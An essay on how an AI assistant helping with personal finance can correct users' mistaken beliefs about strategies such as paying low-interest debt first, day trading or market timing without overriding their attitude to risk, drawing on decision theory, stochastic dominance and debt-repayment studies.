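# Correcting mistaken strategies in personal finance requests without overriding the user's attitude to risk

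## Three requests and the parts they are made of

Many people now take their money questions to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Often they want a budget or an explanation of a term. Sometimes they want help carrying out a plan they have already made, and some of these plans rest on a mistaken belief, such as that day trading provides a steady income or that paying off a low-interest loan before a high-interest credit card saves money. An assistant that simply helps with such a plan will help the user lose money. Steering the user elsewhere may fix the mistake, but it may also decide for the user how much risk to take, which is a separate matter and arguably not the assistant's decision. The problem is how to correct the mistake while leaving the choice of risk to the user.

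### Who asks, and what the assistant can see

On May 15, 2026, OpenAI began letting some paying users in the US connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that more than 200 million people a month were already asking the chatbot personal finance questions. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it includes questions about budgeting and planning for future goals as well as investments, so it doesn't show how many people ask what to do with their shares.

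The connection runs through Plaid, which passes account data from banks to apps and covers more than 12,000 institutions. OpenAI started with subscribers to its Pro plan and added the Plus plan on June 25. By November, free users in the US could link their financial accounts too, according to OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*. Once a user has linked an account, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money, pay bills or place trades. It can also store what OpenAI calls financial memories, such as that the user is saving for a car or still owes money to their parents. The help page's sample questions include a request for a practical plan to pay down credit card debt.

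Anthropic followed on November 5 with a test version for paying US subscribers. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, notes that Google's Gemini can already analyse spending through Google Wallet. The companies differ in how close they let their tools come to giving advice. Anthropic told users that it did not design its version to give investment advice, according to Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too*. OpenAI offers help with paying off debt and reviewing a portfolio, but warns that ChatGPT is neither a registered investment adviser nor a fiduciary (someone legally required to put the client's interests first).

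From linked accounts, an assistant can work out roughly what a user can afford to lose, but it can only guess from past behaviour what the user is willing to lose. OpenAI lists income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing among the things a helpful answer has to account for. Attitude to risk is not on that list, although the announcement elsewhere mentions the user's "priorities", which could include it. OpenAI also warns that some institutions share balances without the annual interest rates, which are the most important numbers for someone deciding which debt to pay first.

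Surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of the public uses AI for help with money. Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones polled 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Three-quarters had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18% of those seekers had used AI tools, which is 13 or 14 in every 100 adults. About a quarter of Gen Z and millennial seekers had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers, according to The Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026). Only 3% of all adults trusted AI "a great deal" on money. In Britain, Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025, and 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice. PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* found that 22.5% of consumers surveyed in September 2026 had used generative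 AI to manage money at least once in the past year, almost the same as the year before.

Other surveys report much higher numbers. *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that 49% of respondents to a worldwide survey by the consultancy EY had used AI for savings or investment decisions. *AI investing survey 2026* (Boston 25 News) reports a figure of three in four from the finance company SoFi, but among investors only. Both firms sell financial or advisory services, and their questions differ too much from Gallup's for the percentages to be compared directly. Still, SoFi found that nearly 80% of the investors who used AI had asked it for specific investment recommendations, and 86% had made some decision based on what it told them. Even if a better sample halved those numbers, many people would be asking for recommendations and acting on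 the answers.

### Ana, Ben and Cara

Ana owes money on a credit card at 24% interest and on a personal loan at 6%. Each $1,000 of debt costs her about $240 a year on the card and about $60 on the loan. She asks an assistant for a repayment schedule that pays off the loan first.

Ben wants to quit his salaried job and wants a day-trading plan that would match his current salary. Day trading means buying and selling shares within the same day to profit from small price movements.

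Cara owns shares and feels that the market is too high. She asks when to sell and when to buy back.

None of the users has asked whether the plan is a good idea, but each request implies that it is, because it combines a goal with a strategy belief, a belief that a given course of action will achieve a given goal. Each request also reflects some attitude to risk, though the user may never have put it into words.

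| | Goal | Strategy belief | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Get out of debt at the lowest cost | Clearing the loan first will do that | Hardly involved: both debts charge interest whatever happens |
| Ben | Live without his employer | Day trading can replace a salary | Apparently willing to stake savings on an uncertain income |
| Cara | End up with more money than if she kept her shares | Someone can pick the right moments to sell and buy | Unclear: happy to own shares, perhaps not to sit through a fall |

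The table is partly guesswork, and an assistant has to make the same guesses. Suppose Ana's brother co-signed the loan and she wants his name off it before Christmas. Then paying it off early is her actual goal, she has no false belief about it, and a lecture on interest rates would be irrelevant. The assistant could find out whether this is the case by asking Ana one question.

Of the three parts, only the strategy belief can be false in the ordinary sense. A belief is false if the world is not as the person takes it to be, however sincerely they hold it. Anyone can check Ana's belief with a calculator. Ben's and Cara's are harder to check, but the record of people who have tried the same thing is evidence about both. A goal doesn't describe the world, so no fact about share prices could make Ben's wish to leave his job false. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief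 ought to change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

Goals and attitudes can still be criticized. Two goals can clash, and a person can come to regret one. A wish can also depend on a belief. If Ben wanted to trade only because he imagined it left his afternoons free, he might no longer want to once he learned that it didn't. People can also misreport their own attitude to risk, in which case the report is false, although the attitude itself is neither true nor false. In all these cases, the assistant can supply a fact or point out the clash, but revising what the user wants is up to the user, and an assistant that does it for them has gone beyond correcting a mistake.

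### Willing, able and well informed

Attitude to risk needs more care because "risk" has several everyday meanings. Suppose a savings account pays 4% for certain, while a fund has even chances of gaining 30% or losing 10% over the year. The fund's expected return, the average of its possible results weighted by their chances, is 10%. Its volatility, or how far results swing around that average, is usually measured by the standard deviation, which here is 20 percentage points. An investment of $10,000 would end the year at $10,400 in the account and at either $13,000 or $9,000 in the fund. Someone who picks the account gives up $600 on average and avoids an even chance of losing $1,000. Two people who know all these figures can choose differently without either making an error.

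Risk preference separates them. It is how much uncertainty a person is willing to accept for the chance of a better outcome. Many advisers and firms call it "risk tolerance." Risk capacity is how large a loss a person's income, savings and time horizon allow them to bear, regardless of how much they are willing to bear. Risk perception is a person's belief about how likely and how large gains and losses are, so it can be wrong.

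A person's preference for risk, capacity to bear it and perception of it may not match. Say that Ben has $30,000 in savings, spends $3,000 a month, and tells the assistant that he would accept the chance of losing half his savings if it might get him out of the office. His stated preference is bold. His capacity is small, because without a salary $30,000 lasts ten months and $15,000 lasts five. Suppose he also misperceives the risk, putting the chance of losing half at one in twenty when it is closer to one in two. An assistant can tell him the real odds and work out how many months his savings would last. This corrects his perception and shows him his capacity without changing his preference.

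If Ben drops the plan at that point, the assistant has not made him more cautious. He was willing to take a one-in-twenty chance of a bad loss, but never an even chance. If he hears the odds, believes them and still wants to go ahead, the assistant has learned something new about his preference. It may still think the plan is a bad one, mainly because of his capacity for loss, and can say so, but Ben no longer has a false belief about the odds for it to correct.

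### Correcting the means

In a means-end correction, the assistant tells the user that their chosen method will serve their goal badly, but leaves the goal as they set it. Ana wants to get out of debt cheaply. The assistant can tell her briefly that paying the loan first will cost more in interest than paying the card first, and set out the schedule with the card first.

Ben's and Cara's requests are harder, because most advice about strategy assumes some level of risk, so correcting the strategy can also change that level. The usual reply to Ben is to keep the job and put the savings into an index fund, which buys the shares on a published list, such as the largest US companies, in fixed proportions. This gives him diversification, meaning his money is spread over many holdings so that the failure of one does little harm, though a fall in the whole market still hurts. It is good general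 advice, but Ben asked for a chance at a different life and seemed willing to take risks to get it. The fund removes most of the risk and nearly all of that chance. Even if it gained 10% in a year, his $30,000 would earn $3,000, or one month's spending. The usual reply therefore corrects his belief about day trading, but it also lowers his risk and drops his goal.

For Cara, the usual correction instead increases risk. It tells her that hardly anyone times the market well and that she should stay invested. But a falling market could not have touched her money while she held it in cash. If her plan would have kept her out of shares for six months of the year, staying invested doubles the time she is exposed. She may not mind if she only wanted a bigger return, but if she asked because she dreads the next crash, the assistant has increased the risk she wanted to avoid.

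Advice that replaces the user's risk preference with another is an override, and a quiet override if nobody tells the user. This can happen without bad intent or false statements. Everything in the replies to Ben and Cara could be accurate.

The assistant could report each plan's expected return and volatility and let the user choose. This works for the savings account and the fund because that example has two options and known odds. Ben and Cara asked for a plan, and there are hundreds of possible ones, so the assistant has to decide which to mention, and a short list of only cautious plans would steer them towards caution. Writing Ben's trading plan as ordered, without correcting his mistake, would also fail to respect his preference, because he would be acting on a one-in-twenty chance that does not exist and taking a risk he didn't agree to.

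Ana's request looks easier mainly because the answer doesn't seem to depend on her attitude to risk. Her debts accrue interest whatever the stock market does, so paying the card first leaves her with more money and, on the face of it, no more risk. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose that plan, however cautious they are. This relation between two plans is called dominance.

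## When a plan is worse whatever the user's attitude to risk

In most pairs of plans, unlike Ana's two ways of repaying her debts, one has the better average result and the other is safer, so the choice depends on the user's risk preference. An assistant that aims to correct only the means then has to know whether a risk preference belongs to the means or to the ends. If Ben's willingness to gamble is part of his goals, the assistant should leave it as it is, but if it is part of his method, talking him out of it might count as correcting the means. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person chooses under uncertainty, disagree about which it is.

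### Ends or means

The standard account is expected utility theory, which represents a person by two sets of numbers. A utility, u(x), measures how much an outcome x is worth to the person, and a probability, p, measures how likely they think it is. The expected utility of a plan with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

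Under expected utility theory, a rational person picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, describes the theory as intended as an account of ideal means-end rationality. The utilities represent the person's ends, and the formula ranks plans as means to those ends.

The formula has no separate term for attitude to risk, so any caution has to show up in the utilities. Suppose someone would rather have $50 than toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. The formula fits this choice only if the first $50 is worth more to them than the second. Their utility then rises more and more slowly as the money increases, which gives a concave curve on a graph. In expected utility theory, risk aversion is nothing more than this curvature. Sometimes that is plainly the right explanation. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn from her book *Risk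 and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines a woman who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. She refuses the coin toss because the second $50 would do almost nothing for her, whatever she feels about gambling.

Buchak's other character enjoys the second $50 as much as the first. He refuses the coin toss because he would rather be sure of something than risk walking away with nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat him like the woman with the bus ticket and assign him a curved utility, although that isn't his reason. Buchak therefore adds a third ingredient, a risk function r. It converts the probability of doing better than the worst result into the weight that the person gives to that possibility. For a plan with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the higher one, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

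REU = u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)]

The function r is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it never falls as p rises. When there are more than two outcomes, the person starts from the worst, x₁, and adds each step up to the best, xₙ, giving each step a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(at least xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

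If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives the chance of doing better less weight than its probability, so they care more about the worst case.

Suppose someone can choose between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $220, with nothing otherwise, and each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 220 = 110, more than 100, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. Someone who values money the same way and agrees about the odds, but has r(p) = p², gives winning a weight of only 0.25. The gamble is then worth 55 to them, so they refuse it.

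The same refusal could come from curved utility. If an expected utility maximiser values money by its square root, so that u($100) is 10, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √220, or about 7.4, which is the utility of $55. The person with r(p) = p² also values the gamble at $55. The two would agree on any other prize at any other probability, as long as losing meant getting nothing. To tell them apart, someone could ask whether they would still refuse if they already had $1,000. The choice is then between $1,100 for certain and even chances of $1,000 and $1,220. The square-root person values this gamble at about $1,107 and accepts it, while the person with r(p) = p² values it at $1,055 and refuses.

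Real people often behave as if they had a separate attitude to risk. Buchak cites a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, however rich or poor, turns down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110. If curved utility alone explains this, that person must also turn down a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. People commonly turn down the first toss, but everyone would accept the second if the possible gain were large enough.

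The other classic case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Each choice can be treated as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both choices, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks. On the other 11, one option pays $1 million each time, while the other pays $5 million on ten and nothing on one. Expected utility theory therefore requires the same answer twice, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. A risk function can fit both because it can give special weight to the step from near-certainty to certainty.

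People might be choosing badly. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) endorses the risk-weighted theory only as a better description of real people than expected utility theory. Buchak goes further and defends such choices as rational. Two people with the same beliefs can both aim to get as much money as possible, yet one may think a long shot is the better way to pursue that aim, while the other thinks a safe, moderate payoff is. In her view, the risk function "measures how an agent structures the realization of his aims" and is neither a belief nor a desire, which would put risk preference among the means.

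Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, agree that caution differs from getting little use out of extra money. They describe a professional gambler who has no fear of risk but turns down an even chance of three copies of a favourite book or none, because he already has one copy and has no use for more. But they think attitudes to risk are still desires, about how chances are distributed. Buchak defines a desire as something we try to make the world fit, and cautious people treat their caution this way when they hedge their bets and turn down gambles. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, a person can value a half chance of $100 at less than $50 even if each dollar is worth the same to them.

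Expected utility theory rules this out by valuing chances only as means to prizes. *How Valuable are Chances?*, an earlier article by the same two philosophers, examines the principle behind this. Under the principle, which they call Chance Neutrality, a person who knows whether they have won shouldn't care what the chance of winning was. They regard this as a claim about what is worth valuing, which goes beyond a requirement to be consistent. They also see no reason why a person's attitude to risk should be the same for every good. Their gambler may bet coolly for money but take no chances with his health, and Ben could similarly be bold with his savings but cautious about the rent.

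### What an assistant may correct

If risk preference is a matter of utilities or of desires about chances, it is part of the user's ends, and a rule that corrects only means doesn't apply to it. On Buchak's theory it is part of the means, so the rule seems to apply, but that doesn't make the preference a mistake. Buchak thinks many different risk functions are rational, just as many different goals are. If so, there is no correct one for the assistant to steer the user towards.

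Only a strict expected utility theorist could call refusing the $220 gamble an error of means, and only if the user valued every dollar equally. An assistant would be unwise to rely on this, partly because the theory is disputed. Stefánsson (2018) examined the strongest argument he could find that moderate risk aversion, such as refusing an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, is irrational. He concluded that the argument depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt. The assistant also can't see whether the user's utility is straight or curved. The square-root person refuses the $220 gamble too, and a strict expected utility theorist wouldn't call that an error.

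A safer rule for the assistant is to correct false beliefs about what a plan will do. Buchak, her critics and the expected utility theorists all agree that a risk preference isn't a belief, so the rule doesn't apply to risk preferences.

Saying that a plan serves the user's goal "badly" can still assume an attitude to risk, even when the judgment looks like plain arithmetic. If the assistant judges plans by their average results in dollars, it has adopted the attitude of someone indifferent to risk. If it judges them by their worst results, it has adopted an extremely cautious one. The assistant can call a plan worse without favoring any attitude to risk only if people with every such attitude would rank it lower. The test for this is dominance.

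### Three kinds of dominance

Plan A dominates plan B *state by state* if A leaves the person at least as well off as B would however things turn out, and better off in at least one case. This comparison needs no probabilities. For example, adding a dollar to one lottery prize makes a ticket better in this sense, whatever the chance of winning that prize.

*First-order* stochastic dominance ("stochastic" means involving chance) compares probabilities. A dominates B if, for every amount of money, A gives at least as high a chance of ending up with that amount or more, and a higher chance for some amount. A can still turn out worse. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $110 if it lands tails. The tails ticket pays nothing if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates because both tickets give a 50% chance of at least $100 and only the tails ticket gives any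 chance of $110.

*Second-order* dominance also takes account of how spread out the results are. A plan's average shortfall is the average amount by which it misses a given target, counting zero whenever it reaches the target. Plan A dominates plan B to the second order if A's average shortfall is no larger than B's at any target and is smaller at some. Every risk-averse expected utility maximiser will then rank A at least as high as B, but people who like risk may prefer B.

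State-by-state dominance implies first-order dominance, which implies second-order dominance, but neither implication holds in reverse. First-order dominance matters most when advising strangers, because expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both respect it. Easwaran (2026) shows why in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. For expected utility, we can turn the dominated plan into the dominating one by raising some of its results and lowering none, splitting a result into equal parts where necessary. Every result counts positively towards the average, so the average utility must rise.

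The risk-weighted formula adds up steps, weighting each by r applied to the chance of getting at least that far. Under first-order dominance, the better plan has at least as high a chance of reaching every step and a higher chance of reaching some, so its total is higher if r always rises with probability. A person who looks only at the worst possible result is an extreme exception. Their r stays at zero until the probability reaches 1, so they may be indifferent between the two plans, but they will never rank the dominated one higher. Easwaran also cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that respect for stochastic dominance may be the only property that all reasonable decision theories share.

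### Three pairs of investments

The table compares three pairs of plans for $10,000 over one year. The cautious investor has the risk function r(p) = p² from the $220 gamble. The bold investor has r(p) = √p, which gives the chance of doing better more weight than its probability. Both value each dollar equally. Before fees, the index fund gains 30% or loses 10%, with the same odds as the fund in the earlier savings account example.

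| Plan | Possible results | Average | Value to the cautious investor | Value to the bold investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund with a 0.1% fee | $12,987 or $8,991, even chances | $10,989 | $9,990 | $11,817 |
| Same index fund with a 0.8% fee | $12,896 or $8,928, even chances | $10,912 | $9,920 | $11,734 |
| One company's shares | $16,000 or $6,000, even chances | $11,000 | $8,500 | $13,071 |
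| Fund of two other companies' shares | $16,000 (25%), $11,000 (50%) or $6,000 (25%) | $11,000 | $9,125 | $12,830 |
| All shares | $13,000 or $9,000, even chances | $11,000 | $10,000 | $11,828 |
| 60% shares, 40% bonds | $11,960 or $9,560, even chances | $10,760 | $10,160 | $11,257 |

The two index funds hold the same shares and differ only in their fees. The cheaper one leaves the investor $91 better off in the good year and $63 better off in the bad one, so it dominates state by state. Over 20 years, money in the more expensive fund would end up about 13% behind, whatever the market did. Anyone who prefers more money to less should switch, and an assistant can say so without asking about risk. It should still check whether selling would trigger a tax bill or an exit fee large enough to cancel the saving, and whether the two funds track the index equally well. These are factual questions,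 which the assistant can look up or ask about.

The assistant's design also matters little in this case. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes proxies, which are AI agents that copy the user's attitude to risk, from "off-the-shelf tools," whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Either kind of agent would recommend the cheaper fund, since cautious and bold people both rank it higher.

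Whether to move from one company's shares to a fund depends on the user's attitude to risk. Here the fund puts half the money into each of two other companies, whose shares have the same odds as the single company's and rise or fall independently of each other. The average result is the same, but the fund halves the chance of ending with only $6,000 and cuts the average shortfall below a target of $11,000 from $2,500 to $1,250. The fund's average shortfall is no larger at any other target, so the fund dominates to the second order and risk-averse users should switch.

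The single company's shares, however, have twice the fund's chance of reaching $16,000. The bold investor values them more highly than the fund and isn't making a mistake, while someone indifferent to risk has no reason to prefer either. A plan that first-order dominates another always has a higher average, so neither of two plans with the same average can dominate the other, whatever the numbers. The advice to diversify therefore depends on the user disliking risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues find robust evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations, so an assistant can reasonably recommend diversification to a user it knows little about. It should give its reason, that diversifying lowers risk for the same expected return, so that a user who wants the better chance of a large gain can object.

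In real markets, shares tend to rise and fall together, so a fund reduces risk less than it does in the table. The table also assumes that the averages are equal, but someone who holds a single company's shares usually believes that those shares will do better than average, and the assistant can ask why.

The 60/40 mix is a common portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. For simplicity, the table treats the bonds as paying 4% for certain, although real bonds can lose value. The all-shares plan gains $240 more than the mix on average, but leaves the investor $560 worse off in the bad year. Neither plan dominates the other, even to the second order, because a dominant plan needs both an average at least as high as the other's and a worst result at least as good. The cautious investor prefers the mix, while the bold investor and someone who looks only at the average prefer all shares. An assistant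 that moved a user from all shares to the mix to correct a supposed error would be overriding the user's risk preference. It could still explain how each plan would perform in a bad year, or point out that this user needs the money in eighteen months and has little capacity to bear a loss.

### Money, odds and how little the test settles

The test counts only money, and people want other things from their investments. Someone may hold shares in a company because their mother worked there, or because they enjoy following its results. Another person may pay for a more expensive fund because its staff answer the phone. Some people like risk for its own sake. Stefánsson and Bradley's framework puts almost no limits on desires about chances, so it doesn't by itself rule out a person who prefers a smaller chance of a prize, and the test has to assume that the user isn't such a person.

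One way to deal with this is to count these other things as part of the outcome, so that the result of holding the shares is "$9,000 and the pleasure of following the company." *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) calls this the redescription strategy. Defenders of expected utility theory use it to explain the Allais choices by adding a person's regret at having turned down a certain million to the outcome of winning nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) records the worry that this makes the theory trivial, since almost any choice counts as rational once someone adds the right feeling to the outcome. An assistant that reasoned this way could never correct anybody, because any user might have an unspoken reason for their choice. It is better for the assistant to count the money and whatever else the user has mentioned, and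 to let the user give other reasons. For example, it could say, "The cheaper fund leaves you with more money in every case. Is there some other reason you hold this one?"

A harder problem is that first-order and second-order dominance both depend on probabilities, which the adviser usually supplies. The case for the two-company fund assumed that the single company's shares had a 50% chance of reaching $16,000. If the user thinks the chance is 70%, their shares average $13,000 and the fund no longer dominates. At 75%, the shares match or beat the fund's chance of reaching any given amount, so they dominate the fund to the first order, and anyone who shares the user's belief and wants more money should keep them. The disagreement is then entirely about risk perception, and the assistant should argue it with evidence about the odds. The comparison of index fund fees doesn't have this problem,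 because it uses no probabilities.

The assistant may not know the odds well either. Stefánsson and Bradley describe two coins. One has come up heads in exactly half of a great many tosses. The other has either two heads or two tails, and nobody has said which. Most people are equally confident of heads with both coins, but would pay more to bet on the one with the long record. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion. Neither expected utility theory, as people usually apply it, nor Buchak's theory allows for it. Stefánsson and Bradley think it can be rational, because a known 50% chance of winning differs from a chance that is either 0% or 100%. If they are right, a user may reasonably care how well the assistant knows a figure, so when the assistant gives a figure such as "50%", it should add whether that comes from a long record or is closer to a guess.

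The test also justifies few corrections. Most real choices about money resemble the choice between all shares and the mix, where one option offers more potential gain and the other more safety. As long as day trading offers some chance, however small, of a larger gain than an index fund could produce in the same time, the index fund cannot first-order dominate it. An assistant that corrected users only when it could show dominance would have little to say to Ben, even if he were badly wrong about his chances.

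But the assistant can correct what Ben believes about his plan without ranking it. It can take the weaker step described earlier, giving him the right odds and leaving the choice to him. Suppose two people are considering the $220 gamble and both wrongly believe that the chance of winning is 80%. The gamble seems worth $176 to someone indifferent to risk and about $141 to the cautious person with r(p) = p², so both plan to turn down the certain $100. The assistant tells them that the chance is really 50%, and the values fall to $110 and $55. The cautious person now takes the $100, and the other still gambles. Both received the same correction and applied their own attitude to risk. The cautious person needs at least a 67% chance of winning to take the gamble and the other needs only about 45%, but the assistant didn't have to know either figure.

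For this to work, the assistant has to find out what the user believes, which it can't infer from their choices alone. Someone who refuses the gamble may be cautious, weighting a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Or they may be indifferent to risk and believe the chance is 25%. In either case they would value the gamble at $55. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell a person's weighting of risk from simple errors in reasoning about probability. The assistant can ask the user what they think the chance is. If they say 50%, they have no false belief to correct, and the assistant should accept the refusal. If they say 25%, they are missing a gamble they would want to take, and correcting them will lead them to take more risk. An assistant that corrected only users who were too optimistic would miss this second case and, across many users, push people towards caution.

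Some users may not want to hear the odds at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection to theories like Buchak's is that people who follow them will sometimes turn down free information. So if her theory is right, not wanting to know can occasionally be consistent with good reasoning. That is a reason to keep the correction short and not repeat it, but a poor reason to leave it out, since the assistant can rarely tell in advance that a user would rather not know.

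## Paying the low-interest debt first

Suppose Ana owes $5,000 on the card at 24% a year, or 2% a month, and $5,000 on the loan at 6% a year, or 0.5% a month. She has stopped using the card for new purchases and can pay $500 a month in total. Each lender requires at least $100 a month, so she is deciding where to send the other $300.

### The two schedules month by month

Each month the lender adds interest to the balance and Ana makes her payment:

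new balance = old balance × (1 + monthly rate) − payment

In the first month, the interest is $100 on the card and $25 on the loan, whichever she pays extra on. If she puts the spare $300 towards the card, she ends the month owing $4,700 on the card and $4,925 on the loan. If she puts it towards the loan, she owes $5,000 and $4,625. The total is $9,625 either way. In the second month, having paid the loan first costs her an extra $4.50, because the card charges 1.5% more interest on that $300 than the loan would. The gap grows each month she puts another $300 towards the loan instead of the card.

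| End of month | Card first: card | Card first: loan | Loan first: card | Loan first: loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,700 | $4,925 | $5,000 | $4,625 |
| 2 | $4,394 | $4,850 | $5,000 | $4,248 |
| 6 | $3,108 | $4,544 | $5,000 | $2,722 |
| 12 | $976 | $4,075 | $5,000 | $374 |
| 13 | $596 | $3,995 | $4,976 | $0 |
| 15 | $0 | $3,647 | $4,167 | $0 |
| 22 | $0 | $223 | $1,070 | $0 |
| 23 | $0 | $0 | $591 | $0 |
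| 25 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she pays the loan first, her card balance stays the same for a year, because the $100 minimum only covers the interest. In month 13, she pays off the loan with $376 and puts the remaining $124 of her $500 toward the card. From then on she puts the full $500 toward the card each month, and she pays it off in month 25 with a last payment of $105. In total she pays 24 × $500 + $105 = $12,105 on debts of $10,000, so the interest is $2,105.

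If she pays the card first, she clears it in month 15 with $212, sends the other $288 to the loan, and clears the loan in month 23 with a last payment of $224. In total, she pays 22 × $500 + $224 = $11,224, of which $1,224 is interest. Paying the loan first costs her about $880 more and takes two months longer.

Since the rates and payments are fixed, the $880 is certain, and no risk preference can justify it. Impatience can't justify it either, because she pays the same $500 a month under both plans for the first 22 months. If her payments were interrupted at any point from the second month on, she would still owe less in total if she had paid the card first. Paying the loan first only gets her a closed account sooner, in month 13 instead of month 15.

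### How people divide their repayments

Many people with several debts ignore the interest rates. Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, used British data that linked all the credit cards a person held. The main figures, from a University of Nottingham summary with the same title (2019), cover 1.4 million people over two years. To minimize interest, people with two cards should have sent 97.1% of their payments above the minimum to the card with the higher rate. They sent 51.5%, although the rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average.

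Instead, they roughly followed balance matching, dividing their payments in proportion to the balances. Someone who owes $3,000 on one card and $1,000 on another sends three-quarters of the money to the first, regardless of the cards' interest rates. Gathergood and colleagues found that this rule captures more than half of the predictable variation in repayments and that people tend to stick with it over time.

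The share of misdirected payments was the same however much people stood to save, so small savings don't explain why people ignore the rates. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user with large debts has already worked out the cheapest order.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in the US. In *How do Americans repay their debt?*, Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019) examined credit bureau records covering $3.6 billion in balances and 713,157 observations, each covering one person's two cards in one month. The correlation between people's actual payments and those predicted by balance matching was 0.61. But splitting payments equally between the cards fitted about as well, and the records contain no interest rates, so they can't be used to work out how much these habits cost Americans. The researchers also had to discard most of their original records, mainly because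 lenders hadn't reported payments.

Ana's two balances are equal, so under balance matching she would first pay $250 toward each debt. If she kept splitting her payments evenly until the loan was gone, she would finish in 24 months and pay about $1,704 in interest. That is cheaper than paying the loan first, but she wouldn't pay off either debt until month 22.

The British cardholders made the usual mistake of behaving as if interest rates didn't matter. Ana goes further by planning to send every spare dollar to the lower-interest debt. She may have misunderstood how interest works, but the plan is unusual enough that she may also have a reason for it, or be following advice to start with whichever debt she can pay off soonest.

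### Small wins and what they cost

The best-known advice of this kind is the "debt snowball," which the American radio host Dave Ramsey made popular. The borrower pays off the smallest debt first, then the next smallest, regardless of interest rates. Ramsey accepts that paying the highest-rate debt first costs less, but he argues that people need some quick wins or they will give up.

Some evidence supports him. In *Can Fighting Small Battles Help Win the War?*, Gal and McShane (2012) studied clients of a debt-settlement program. Business Standard's *To get out of debt, it may help to think small* puts their number at nearly 6,000. The more accounts clients had closed, the more likely they were to clear all their debts. According to a USA Today opinion article (2015) by a colleague of McShane's, the amount they had repaid made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the number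 of closed accounts. This is a correlation, though, and people who close accounts early may simply be better organized or have steadier incomes.

A later study, which Kettle and three colleagues published in 2016, deals with part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. Kettle describes it in *How debt repayment strategies affect consumer motivation to get out of debt*. The study used data from a budgeting app that employers provide to their staff, and an early summary, printed alongside Cryder and Xiao (2014) in *Spending Credit Like a Windfall Gain*, puts the sample at 2,522 clients. The same person tended to repay more after a month of concentrating payments on one card than after a month of spreading them out. Experiments suggested that a sense of progress was the reason. People who imagined owing $4,500 and $500 felt they had made more progress if a payment went to the smaller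 debt. But Kettle declined to say which debt to pay first, because he couldn't tell from the data how much faster people repay.

In *Small Victories*, Brown and Lahey measured the effect of task order, using typing instead of debt. They gave 91 people half an hour to retype 150 strings of characters arranged in five columns. The columns grew from 10 strings to 50 for one group, shrank from 50 to 10 for another, and had 30 strings each for a third. The first group took 11.1 seconds per string and the second took 12.5, so starting with the short columns made people about 13% more productive. The groups were small, and half an hour of typing is very different from two years of repayments.

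Brown and Lahey then asked what a 13% boost would be worth to someone with two $10,000 loans, one at 10%, who pays $300 a month. Suppose clearing the 10% loan first let her pay $339 a month. (The paper prints $369, but its results match $339.) She would get out of debt sooner if the other loan charged 16% or less, but pay less in total only if it charged 12% or less. They use the 13% only as an illustration. Their general point is that small wins can make up for a small difference in rates but not a large one.

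Amar, Ariely and colleagues, in *Winning the Battle but Losing the War*, treat the same habit as a costly bias. They had students manage six debts in a game of 25 one-year rounds and paid them more for finishing with less debt. The larger debts mostly had higher rates. A perfect player would have finished with $29,428 of debt, and one who always paid the smallest debt with $47,861. In the first experiment, none of the 162 players consistently paid the highest-rate debt first, and the average player finished $12,051 worse off than a perfect one.

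The game shows how much it costs to pay small debts first, but it can't show whether doing so motivates people to keep repaying, because players couldn't spend the money on anything else. Amar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that closing small accounts may help when people would otherwise spend the money on a new purchase. So their results don't contradict the studies of motivation. The results also don't show whether people think paying the smallest debt first is cheapest, or know that it isn't and do it for the satisfaction. An assistant needs to know which is true of its user, because only the first is a false belief.

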